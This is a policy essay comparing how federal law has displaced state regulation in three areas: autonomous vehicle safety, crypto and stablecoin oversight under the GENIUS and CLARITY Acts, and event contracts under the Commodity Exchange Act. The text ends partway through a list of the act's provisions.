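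The 1966 act displaces state law one standard at a time, whereas the federal law on vehicle emissions barred most states from setting any standards of their own. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. Where no federal standard exists, a state can set one that stays in force until a federal standard replaces it, which avoids a regulatory gap. In 1969, a federal appeals court let New York and Vermont keep Chrysler's new auxiliary headlamp off their roads because the federal lighting standard did not cover it.

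The act also preserves injury lawsuits, except those that would defeat a deliberate federal plan, as in the *Geier* airbag case. The plan in *Geier* required only 10% of each company's 1987 cars to have airbags or other automatic restraints, and it raised the share in later years.

In *Williamson*, where a family sued Mazda over a rear lap belt, the Court explained why a federal choice based on cost does not by itself block state lawsuits. Regulators weigh costs in most standards, so if that were enough, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum.

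The Court also held in 2002 that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not preempt injury suits. Together these rulings mean that the lack of NHTSA rules on driving software does not displace state law, but a deliberate federal choice might. If NHTSA lets companies leave out steering wheels to speed AV adoption, a company could cite *Geier* to fight a claim that its car should have had one.

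### Why the old standards missed driverless behavior

Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and assume a competent person will use it. The brake standard, for example, measures how quickly a car stops once someone applies the brakes. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, NHTSA acknowledges that the standard does not address whether an AV brakes when it should.

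State driving tests do not fill this gap because they examine one person at a time and are designed for ordinary human eyesight and judgment. The software in a robotaxi fleet may see better than any person but repeat the same strange mistake in thousands of vehicles.

NHTSA can order recalls for some of these failures after they appear. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. The recall power constrains companies, but it doesn't require them to show in advance that their software drives well.

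### The bills of 2017

Congress came close to changing this in 2017. The House bill, which became the SELF DRIVE Act, passed committee 54–0, according to Next TV's *House Energy & Commerce Committee Turns Key on Autonomous Vehicles*. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, would have preferred no preemption but said negotiators had narrowed it. The full House passed the bill by voice vote in September, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October.

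The House bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of AVs unless their rules matched a federal standard. Automotive Fleet's *House to Weigh Self-Driving Car Bill After Recess* describes this as overriding state laws on the vehicles' mechanical, hardware and software systems. States would have kept control of registration, driver licensing, insurance and traffic law, and people could still have sued over injuries. Neither bill covered heavy trucks.

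In return, companies would have had to submit safety assessments to the federal government, under a rule due within two years. But regulators could not have made a company wait for their review before putting vehicles on the road. The bill would also have raised each manufacturer's limit on vehicles exempt from federal standards, from 2,500 a year to 100,000 by the third year.

Under the 1966 act, states lost power over an aspect of vehicle design only once a federal standard covered it. The proposal would have ended their power over AV design at once, whether or not a federal standard existed. Few states had AV design rules, so the public would have lost little protection at first. The greater harm would have been the loss of pressure on industry and Congress if the federal rule arrived late.

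In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to require seatbelt reminders for rear seats. The agency finished the rule in early 2025, and Covington reports that it has since postponed compliance until September 2028. That is 16 years after Congress ordered the rule, even though it involves a warning light and a chime that carmakers already sold.

The Senate bill never got a floor vote. In March 2018 five Democratic senators demanded stronger safety requirements and limits on clauses that force injured passengers into private arbitration. Four days later, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to other legislation that year, and it expired in January 2019.

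### Guidance, crash reports and state permits

NHTSA relied on voluntary guidance in place of a statute. In its 2017 guidance, the agency invited companies to publish safety self-assessments and asked states to leave vehicle design and performance to the federal government. States largely went along, although the request had no legal force. NHTSA last supplemented this guidance in 2020.

In June 2021, NHTSA imposed the first binding federal duty written for AVs, ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has amended it three times, and the latest version, from June 2025, allows five days and no longer covers some minor crashes. Covington considers these latest changes modest. In May 2026, NHTSA used reports filed under the order, along with video, to open an investigation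 into Texas crashes involving vehicles from the AV company Avride.

Nevada passed the first AV law in 2011, ten years before the federal reporting order. California began issuing testing permits in 2014 and has allowed tests without a person in the car since 2018. Companies that want to charge for rides there also need permission from a second state agency. Arizona and Texas let companies operate with far less paperwork, though a 2025 Texas law requires state authorization for driverless commercial service.

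### Cruise in San Francisco

The best test of state permits came on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting after the crash.

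| Response | Days after the crash |
| --- | --- |
| NHTSA opens an investigation into Cruise vehicles near pedestrians | 14 |
| California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 |
| Cruise recalls 950 vehicles to change their software | 36 |
| NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports | 364 |

NHTSA started investigating first, but California was the first to take the vehicles off the road. A state that requires permits can stop a company when the state loses confidence in the vehicles or in what the company tells it. NHTSA usually has to build a case that a defect exists or persuade the company to recall its vehicles voluntarily.

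The recall applied in every state, while California's suspension covered only California. But Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, so the state's action had national effects. California had also let Cruise expand that summer despite complaints from firefighters, so a permit system did not guarantee caution. Still, the case suggests that federal recalls are a poor substitute for permits when a regulator needs to act within weeks.

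### Federal rules in 2026

In the first half of 2026, NHTSA proposed several rule changes to accommodate vehicles without manual controls. These vehicles would no longer need a visible gear display, windshield wipers, defrosters or a brake pedal, but they would still have to meet the same stopping distances. The proposals make sense, since wipers are unnecessary without a driver who needs to see through the windshield, but they remove old requirements without adding any for how the vehicles drive themselves.

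In June NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program proposed in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary program was too weak.

Federal rules on how AVs drive are further off. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency wants to identify the "behavioral competencies" an AV needs and create tests for them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even if it does, the first federal driving standard will come almost 18 years after Nevada's law. A United Nations body approved a model regulation for AVs in June 2026 with American support. That may help NHTSA, but the United States would still have to write its own rule.

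The Transportation Department has also published broader plans. Secretary Sean Duffy announced one strategy in September (Guthrie, 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built 'at the speed of Trump'*), and another plan sets out a federal path from limited deployments to broader use (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). Neither plan is itself a safety standard.

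Companies that cannot wait for new rules can ask for exemptions. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Its federal exemption for demonstrations does not allow it to charge for rides, so in September 2025 it asked for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA must generally find that such an exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. The agency had not decided by late June 2026.

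Rather than seek an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, Tesla certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab. NHTSA had proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement ten weeks before the audit, which suggests it thought the requirement still mattered. Because Tesla could certify the vehicles itself, they were carrying passengers before the government had examined its reasoning.

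### Driverless trucks

Trucks face similar problems. Federal rules require a truck's driver to set out warning devices after a breakdown, which is impossible if nobody is on board. Regulators refused to let the truck company Aurora use lights on the cab instead, and Aurora sued. It dropped the suit in October 2025 and received a temporary waiver in January 2026.

States are writing their own truck rules. California had long kept heavy trucks out of its AV permit program. The state's Teamsters union sued the Department of Motor Vehicles in August over its new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

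A federal framework for driverless trucks has made more progress in Congress than one for cars. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarizes its provisions on driverless trucks. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to make a "safety case", a documented, evidence-backed argument that a truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. A human would have to be on board any school bus or any truck carrying hazardous materials.

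The bill would extend the existing preemption law for trucks to driverless trucks. Under that law, the department can block state safety rules that are weaker than federal ones. It can also block a stricter rule, but only after finding that the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The law works more like a floor, with a federal veto over stricter rules, than a ceiling, which may help explain why the bill won so many votes from both parties.

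The bill was still pending after the November midterms. Public transit advocates want Democrats to start over, mostly for reasons unrelated to AVs. But Representative Rick Larsen, likely the next chair of the committee, has said there is no time to do that (Wilson 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### The new SELF DRIVE Act

The equivalent bill for cars is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February. It would require manufacturers to write a safety case showing that an AV poses no unreasonable risk before they could sell it. Once a manufacturer had a safety case, states could not prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale of the vehicle or its introduction into interstate commerce.

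| | 1966 act | 2017 House bill | 2026 House bill, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State rules displaced | Rules on an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers | Rules on AV design, construction or performance | Bans on selling AVs, and duties to report crashes to the state |
| What triggers displacement | A federal standard takes effect | The bill becomes law | For sales bans, the company writes a safety case; for crash reports, the bill becomes law |
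| Main federal duty | Meet the standard | Submit a safety assessment | Write a safety case |
| Injury lawsuits | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

The new bill improves on the 2017 version by requiring companies to write a safety case even before NHTSA writes a rule. But each company would judge its own safety case, and NHTSA would see it only on request. If NHTSA missed the September 30, 2027 deadline for the rule, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

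The bill leaves unclear whether states could still require operating permits. It preserves traffic laws, vehicle registration and safety inspections, among other powers, but does not mention permits. A permit to run a taxi service is not obviously a limit on selling cars. However, Waymo puts its own vehicles into service instead of selling them, so it could argue that refusing it a permit partly prohibits their introduction into commerce. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, expects a large effect, writing that the bill would "slice that patchwork to tatters", as quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

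The ban on state crash reporting could also slow states down. Companies would report crashes to a federal database that state agencies could consult, but the companies would have at least 30 days to report. California suspended Cruise 22 days after a crash. Under this bill, police and witnesses would still have told the state about that crash, but Cruise could lawfully have waited another week or more before reporting it to the database.

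Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety in January, warned against legislation that would "cripple" regulators' ability to respond to unproven technology. In February a House panel advanced the bill 12–11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democratic cosponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, but still expected an eventual bipartisan deal. In May the full Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48–1 to approve a broader vehicle safety bill that had no major AV provisions.

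Another proposal, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from August, would end common-law liability for failing to exceed federal vehicle standards. Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* that the trucking industry supports it. The Williamson family's suit against Mazda would probably have failed under such a law, because Mazda had met the federal standard. The bill's effect on AVs is harder to predict because no federal standard yet covers how they drive.

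A House bill introduced in July would require AV companies to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency crews and let officials digitally block AVs from entering an emergency zone. Waymo supports the bill and already does much of what it requires, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026). San Francisco was considering fines for blocking emergency crews at the time, so this looks like a small case of local pressure making a national rule more attractive.

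### Did the failure of the 2017 bills cost lives?

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths but think earlier and wider use of AVs would have saved many lives.

The argument depends on how many miles AVs would have driven. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AVs drove 1% of all miles and had 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would save 320 lives a year (40,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 1% is 33 billion miles. A busy robotaxi covers perhaps 50,000 miles a year, so driving that many miles would take about 660,000 robotaxis.

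Actual driverless mileage was far lower. Waymo, which accounted for most of the country's driverless miles, had completed about 50 million by the end of 2024. If the 2017 bills had led to ten times as many, the additional miles would have saved about four lives on the same assumptions. A hundred times as many would have saved about 48.

The law does not seem to have been the main limit on deployment in those years. Waymo used ordinary cars with steering wheels, which met federal standards, so the cap on exemptions did not hold it back. Arizona, Florida and Texas welcomed AVs, yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020, and the service stayed small for years. Argo AI, a competitor backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 because its investors no longer expected a profitable product soon.

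Regulation did hold back some designs. In 2022, General Motors asked NHTSA for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel. NHTSA had still not decided when GM abandoned the vehicle in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The 2017 bills might have helped in that case, but they would have done much less about states such as New York, which required a person at the wheel throughout this period. Frazier and Thierer themselves say that states would have remained free to regulate road safety mostly as before, and that the bills could have gone further against restrictive state rules. This weakens their claim, because the bills would have left in place many of the barriers they blame.

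Their better argument is that software improves with experience, so a slow start may delay widespread use of AVs. In a 2017 study for RAND, Kalra and Groves modeled this and found that introducing AVs when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over several decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That finding assumes AVs are already safer than human drivers when introduced, which nobody had shown in 2017.

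The safety evidence is much stronger now. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (plausible range 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in the most serious crashes over 127 million miles through September 2025.

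There is still little evidence on deaths alone. A study of 56.7 million miles is too small to show an 80% reduction in deaths, because average American drivers would have been involved in less than one fatal crash over that distance. The comparison also covered city streets in places with mild weather, while a large share of road deaths happen on rural roads and highways. The results are only for Waymo, and Cruise's record and the investigation of Avride are reasons not to assume that every company's AVs drive as well.

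Delay will do more harm if AVs keep spreading. On the same assumptions, AVs driving 10% of all miles would save 3,200 lives a year, so a law that made them reach that share a year later could do far more harm than the failure of the 2017 bills did. State bans on driverless operation are more likely to cause such a delay than state rules on vehicle design, which hardly exist.

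## Crypto: state licences first, then a federal framework

States mostly stayed out of vehicle design, but they were the main regulators of American crypto companies for about a decade. Congress then passed the *GENIUS Act* (2025), which sets federal rules for stablecoins that resemble New York's earlier ones. Congress has not passed a similar law for crypto exchanges, which faced many of the same state licences. Comparing stablecoins with exchanges helps show how much state regulation contributed to the federal standard.

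A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually $1. In June 2025 more than $250 billion of stablecoins were in circulation, about 99% of them tied to the dollar, according to Paul Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*. The main danger is a run, in which holders all try to cash in at once and the issuer cannot pay them. A reserve requirement addresses this by making the issuer hold safe assets worth at least as much as its coins.

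The type of asset matters as well as the amount. Suppose an issuer has sold 100 million coins and holds $100 million in government debt when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the debt is due in three months, it loses about $250,000, which a small amount of capital can absorb. If it is due in ten years, it loses roughly $8 million, and the last holders to redeem may get nothing.

### State licenses and the BitLicense

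Paul Weiss notes that most stablecoin issuers operated under state money transmitter laws. A money transmitter license lets a company take money from one person and deliver it to another. States usually require the company to post a bond, hold safe assets against what it owes customers, and submit to inspections. Every state except Montana requires such a license, so a company serving the whole country needed dozens. States also disagreed about whether crypto counted as money.

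New York created a separate license for crypto businesses, the BitLicense, which took effect in June 2015. The state's financial regulator sets how much capital each licensee must hold based on its risks. A licensee that stores customers' crypto must hold the same type and amount that it owes them, and it may not lend or pledge those assets. Licensees must also test their computer systems for weaknesses at least once a year and get approval before launching a materially new product.

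At least ten companies left New York that summer, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. They complained about the cost of applying and the amount of customer information they would have to collect. The state was also slow, issuing only three BitLicenses by January 2017, although some companies used a state trust charter instead.

A licence is partly meant to drive away badly run companies, so the departures do not show that the rules were too strict. A year after Bitfinex left, hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoins from it, and it spread the loss across its customers. But Kraken, which has had a much better record, left too, so New Yorkers also lost access to a reasonably safe exchange.

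In June 2022 New York published guidance for dollar-backed stablecoins issued under its supervision. It required full reserves, limited which assets the reserves could contain, and gave holders a right to redeem at face value, normally within two business days. The regulator could enforce these terms through a company's licence or charter, so they count as a safety standard even though the state called them guidance.

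### What state supervision caught and missed

That guidance came a month after the collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin with about $18 billion in circulation. TerraUSD had no conventional reserve. Instead, a holder could exchange one coin for $1 worth of newly created Luna, another token from the same company. Redeeming a coin required creating an eightieth of a Luna when Luna traded at $80, but ten Luna when the price fell to 10 cents. Redemptions increased the supply of Luna and pushed its price down, so later redemptions required creating even more of it. Both tokens lost nearly all their value within days.

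New York had never approved TerraUSD, but this did little to protect people who bought it elsewhere. The company behind it was based in Singapore, and a state cannot easily inspect a foreign company or keep its token off the internet.

The exchange FTX failed that November, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Much of the money had gone to a trading firm owned by FTX's founder. The main exchange was in the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans. Its American affiliate held money transmitter licenses in many states but no BitLicense. New York had banned lending customer assets to prevent this kind of misuse, and it had kept the company out. Elsewhere, FTX's American customers lost access to their accounts despite the affiliate's ordinary licenses.

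State securities regulators did identify some of the problems early. In October 2022 a Texas official told a bankruptcy court that FTX appeared to be selling unregistered securities through accounts that paid interest. Several states had acted against a similar company, Celsius, nine months before it froze withdrawals. These actions concerned registration, though, and did not uncover the missing money at FTX.

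New York's supervision did better with a stablecoin that the state had licensed. The New York trust company Paxos issued a coin under the brand of Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. In February 2023, when about $16 billion worth of the coins were in circulation, the state ordered Paxos to stop creating them because of unresolved problems in Paxos's oversight of its relationship with Binance. Paxos kept redeeming the coins at $1 and wound them down without a run. The reserve rules protected holders, but the state was slow to notice the other problems. It had approved the coin in 2019, and in 2025 it fined Paxos $26.5 million for failures that included weak checks on Binance.

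A month after that order, the stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents. Its issuer, Circle, held a BitLicense, but $3.3 billion of the coin's reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The price recovered after the federal government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Even a fully reserved stablecoin can therefore lose value if a bank holding its reserves fails, and a state regulator has limited means of rescuing a bank.

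### Who may issue a stablecoin

The GENIUS Act makes it a crime to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval, punishable by up to five years in prison. It allows three kinds of issuer:

- subsidiaries of federally insured banks and credit unions
- companies approved by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal bank regulator
- companies approved by a state

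A public company outside finance, such as a large retailer, can issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of two federal bank regulators vote unanimously to allow it. From July 2028, exchanges generally may not sell Americans a stablecoin from an unapproved issuer, unless the issuer is foreign and subject to comparable rules.

Regulators have 120 days to decide on a complete federal application. If they miss the deadline, the application is approved automatically. They can refuse only if the applicant's business would be unsafe or unsound. The deadline protects companies from the kind of delay they faced in New York, but an understaffed agency could let through an issuer it had not properly examined.

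The law's definition of a payment stablecoin leaves out coins like TerraUSD, the largest stablecoin failure so far. It covers only coins that issuers must redeem for a fixed amount of money, and TerraUSD's holders could redeem only for Luna. The federal rules on reserves would therefore probably not apply to such a coin. Congress did not ban coins that rely solely on another token from the same company, but it barred anyone from marketing them as payment stablecoins and told the Treasury to study them.

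### Reserves and disclosure

The act's reserve rules for the coins it covers are close to New York's, and in places the wording is nearly the same. For example, both let issuers lend cash overnight against Treasury debt if the borrower posts extra collateral.

| | New York guidance, 2022 | GENIUS Act, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backing | Full, at the end of each business day | At least one to one |
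| Treasury debt | Bills bought within three months of maturity | Bills, notes and bonds within 93 days of maturity |
| Bank deposits | Allowed within limits the state approves | Allowed, with regulators setting rules on concentration |
| Redemption | Normally within two business days | "Timely", with no number of days |
| Accountants' checks | Month-end and one random day each month, plus yearly checks of controls | Monthly report, plus a yearly audit for issuers above $50 billion |
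| False monthly reports | State enforcement | Federal crime for executives who knowingly certify them |
| Issuer's bankruptcy | Reserves kept separate for holders | Holders' claims come first |

Losing the random check matters because a company that knows the date of every inspection can borrow assets for the day. The criminal penalty partly makes up for this. Losing the two-day limit also matters, since slow redemptions can start a run, but the act lets regulators set their own limit.

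Bankruptcy priority is the clearest improvement. A state can make an issuer keep its reserves in separate accounts, but only Congress can change federal bankruptcy law. Under the act, if reserves fall short, holders' remaining claims are paid before those of all other creditors.

Congress also barred issuers from paying interest to people who hold their coins. The ban does not stop exchanges from paying interest to their customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026).

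### The state option

A company that is not an insured bank can choose state regulation if it has no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding. Its state's rules must be "substantially similar" to the federal ones, and the three federal officials must unanimously find that those rules meet or exceed the federal requirements. If they reject a state's rules, the state gets at least 180 days to fix them and can appeal a second rejection to a federal court.

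An issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to come under joint federal and state supervision, or it must stop issuing coins until it shrinks back below that threshold. Federal regulators can waive this requirement. They must presume in favor of a waiver if the issuer's state has a certified regime that was in place at least 90 days before the act and has already approved an issuer. New York fits that description well, provided its regime is certified, and its regulator could then remain the sole supervisor of an issuer well above $10 billion.

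The Treasury Department's *GENIUS Act Broad-Based Principles* (2026), a rule proposed in April, explains how officials would judge whether a state's regime is similar enough to the federal one. State rules on reserves and money laundering would have to be consistent with federal rules. States would have more say over capital, and still more over licensing and supervision. They could also add requirements, provided these did not conflict with federal law or make the state regime too different from the federal one.

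The Treasury says this gives states wide latitude. KPMG's *GENIUS Act Treasury Proposal on State Level Regulatory Regimes* (2026) finds "minimal flexibility" in the requirements that states are supposed to adjust. The two descriptions partly concern different things, and states seem to have latitude mostly in how they run their programs rather than in what they require of reserves.

The act largely sets minimum requirements that states may exceed, but federal agencies may not add to the requirements in its main section on issuers. Capital rules, for instance, may not exceed what an issuer needs to keep operating. If a new danger appears, a state could act on it before Congress amends the law, but only for companies that have chosen that state.

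Companies could choose which state licenses them. Alston & Bird's *Implementation of the GENIUS Act's 'Substantially Similar' Regulatory Framework* (2026) raises the possibility of competition among states, since approval in one can let an issuer operate nationwide. Uniform reserve rules should prevent the worst outcome, but a state could still attract issuers by inspecting them less often, and people in other states would share the risk.

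### Which state laws survive

The act overrides state licensing requirements for federally approved issuers and the subsidiaries of insured banks. A company approved by one certified state also does not need a license from any other state. Apart from licensing, the act preserves state consumer protection laws, "including common law, and the remedies available thereunder".

Suppose Wyoming wins certification and approves an issuer that sells coins in California. California passed its own crypto licensing law in 2023, but it could not require this issuer to hold a license under that law. If the issuer lied to a California customer about its fees, the customer could still sue under California law.

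Consumer protection law may be hard to separate from licensing law. States often make consumer protections a condition of a license, such as a bond that pays customers if the company fails. The act preserves state consumer laws except those "relating to" licensing, and courts have read similar phrases broadly in other statutes. An issuer could argue that the bond requirement is part of licensing and is therefore preempted. Even if that argument fails, states will have fewer chances to find problems early, because they usually inspect companies as part of licensing them.

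Rules continue to protect the public during the transition. States lose their licensing power over an issuer only when the issuer gains approval from the federal government or a certified state, so one set of duties replaces another, much as under the 1966 vehicle safety act.

### Late rules and a fixed start date

Congress gave regulators until July 18, 2026 to write their rules, and they missed the deadline. The OCC had published its proposal in February. It was 376 pages long and included a $5 million minimum capital requirement for new issuers, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *OCC issues proposed rule on stablecoin regulation* (2026). In mid-August, the Treasury was still proposing rules on who could sell stablecoins, as Cohn (2026) reports in *Treasury proposes GENIUS Act rules on who can sell stablecoin*.

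The OCC finished its main rule on October 21, about three months late. The rule covers reserves, redemption, capital and supervision, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

The act takes effect on January 18, 2027. Congress set the effective date as the earlier of 18 months after the law's passage or 120 days after the final federal rules. The 18-month date applies because 120 days after the OCC's rule would be February 18.

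A three-month delay is short compared with the vehicle cases, and the design of the law probably helped. Issuers needed the rules finished because issuing without approval becomes illegal when the act takes effect, and companies cannot get federal approval until an agency has a process for granting it. The head of the OCC wanted a rule by November so that the agency could process applications in the new year, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*. Automakers had no comparable reason to hurry NHTSA, because they could sell automated vehicles without a federal driving standard.

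Regulators can excuse companies with pending federal applications from the act's requirements for up to a year after it takes effect. Doing so often would delay the standard in practice.

### The 1996 securities law

Congress is also considering a federal framework for the rest of the crypto market, and its preemption provisions draw on a 1996 law about stocks. Before that law, a company selling shares nationally could face review in every state. Some states judged whether the investment was fair as well as whether the company had described it honestly. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because it considered the investment too risky.

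The National Securities Markets Improvement Act (1996) ended state review of "covered securities", which include shares listed on major exchanges, mutual funds and many private offerings. States kept the power to prosecute fraud, collect fees and require companies to file notices.

For listed shares, this removed a second layer of review, since companies still had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish audited accounts. But under an SEC exemption called Rule 506, a company can raise unlimited money privately, mostly from wealthy investors, by filing a short notice after its first sale. The SEC does not review these offerings in advance, and since 1996 the states cannot either. Rule 506 offerings now raise more than $1 trillion a year.

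The same statute therefore left one group of investments under a federal standard and another with no advance review. Limiting most private sales to wealthy buyers partly substitutes for that review, because those buyers can better afford a loss, but it does not make fraudulent offerings easier to spot.

### The CLARITY Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would divide oversight of crypto between two federal regulators. The SEC would oversee tokens sold to raise money. Trading in "digital commodities", a category meant to include bitcoin, would go to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which is in a separate dispute with states over event contracts. The House passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, and Senate committees then worked on their own versions.

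The House text uses the 1996 law as its model. It would treat certain digital assets as covered securities, so states could not require their registration. Exchanges and brokers would register federally and follow national rules on holding customers' assets.

State securities regulators object that the bill would weaken their power to protect investors. The 1996 law let them keep bringing fraud cases, and supporters of the new bill can point to similar protection for fraud enforcement. However, these regulators get most of their power from securities laws. If Congress declares a token a commodity, a defendant may argue that those laws no longer apply. Clear wording could fix this, and the states' early cases against crypto lenders give the regulators good reason to want it.

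A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 49–50 on September 15, 2026, which NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) calls a "stinging defeat". Senator Cynthia Lummis later accused the bill's Democratic opponents of rejecting safeguards for customers' money, but EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) points out that the Senate had not voted separately on those provisions. The bill was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer* (2026). It will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it by then.

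Four years after FTX failed, there is still no general federal rule on how crypto exchanges must hold customers' assets. New York's rule remains in force because Congress did not override state rules before trying to agree on a replacement.

### Did the states speed up the federal law?

State licensing gave stablecoin companies a reason to want a federal law, much as Hills would predict, because one federal approval could replace dozens of state ones. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved national trust charters for five crypto companies. They included Paxos, which already had a New York charter, so even a company that had met the strictest state's rules saw value in a federal charter.

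The timing suggests that this pressure was not enough by itself. The BitLicense was seven years old when TerraUSD collapsed, and Congress did most of its serious work on a stablecoin bill after that. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act in June 2025, after crypto companies had spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections and a president who supported them had taken office. Companies also wanted federal recognition because it would make banks and merchants more willing to handle their coins.

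State regulation may have slowed the negotiations. In 2021 a group of federal regulators proposed letting only insured banks issue stablecoins. State-licensed companies already had billions of dollars of coins in circulation, so Congress had to decide how to treat those companies. When a House committee approved a bill in 2023, its senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, objected that it would let states approve issuers without enough Federal Reserve control.

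Crypto exchanges are the best comparison for stablecoin issuers. They also needed state licenses across the country, and FTX's failure gave Congress an obvious reason to act, but their bill stalled. That bill is harder because it has to classify thousands of tokens and divide power between two agencies. Stablecoins raised a narrower problem, and New York had already shown that a company could keep full reserves and still make money.

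State regulation therefore probably did little to speed up the federal standard, but it strongly influenced what that standard required. Without New York's guidance, Congress would probably still have required full reserves, because the danger of a run is well known. But it would have had to work out the details without an American example of how they performed when a $16 billion coin shut down.

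## Event contracts: a federal regulator's exclusive authority against state gambling law

Congress overrode state licensing rules for stablecoins after years of debate, but it has made no comparable decision about event contracts, which let people trade on whether something will happen. The exchange Kalshi and its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), argue that a statute that began as a law on grain markets already displaces state gambling law for these contracts. Federal appeals courts disagree on this question. Meanwhile, Kalshi has sold sports contracts across most of the country, including in states that ban sports betting.

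### How an event contract works

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Chicago Bears win on Sunday and nothing if they don't. One trader buys "Yes" for 60 cents, another buys "No" for 40 cents, and the exchange's clearinghouse holds the dollar until the game ends. The "Yes" buyer makes 40 cents if the Bears win and loses 60 cents if they don't. Traders commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance of winning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

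A sportsbook offers almost the same bet at odds of −150, which means risking $150 to win $100. The main difference is that a sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet itself, so it pays winners from its own money and profits when customers lose. An exchange matches traders with each other and charges fees.

Event contracts can also serve as insurance. A hotel that loses business when the local team misses the playoffs could buy contracts that pay out if that happens. Some businesses may do this, but most people who buy contracts on a Sunday game are probably just betting on it.

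### The Commodity Exchange Act

The Commodity Exchange Act regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Its predecessor, the Grain Futures Act of 1922, covered agreements to buy or sell grain later at a price fixed now. Such trading has always looked a little like gambling, because a speculator who never takes delivery of the grain is in effect betting on its price. In the 1970s Congress created the CFTC and gave it sole charge of these markets, so that a national exchange would answer to one regulator.

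Five provisions of the act matter in the dispute with the states:

- The CFTC has "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps traded on a registered exchange.
- Since 2010, the definition of a swap has included a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".
- Since 2000, an exchange has been able to list a new contract by certifying in writing that it complies with the law. It does not have to wait for approval.
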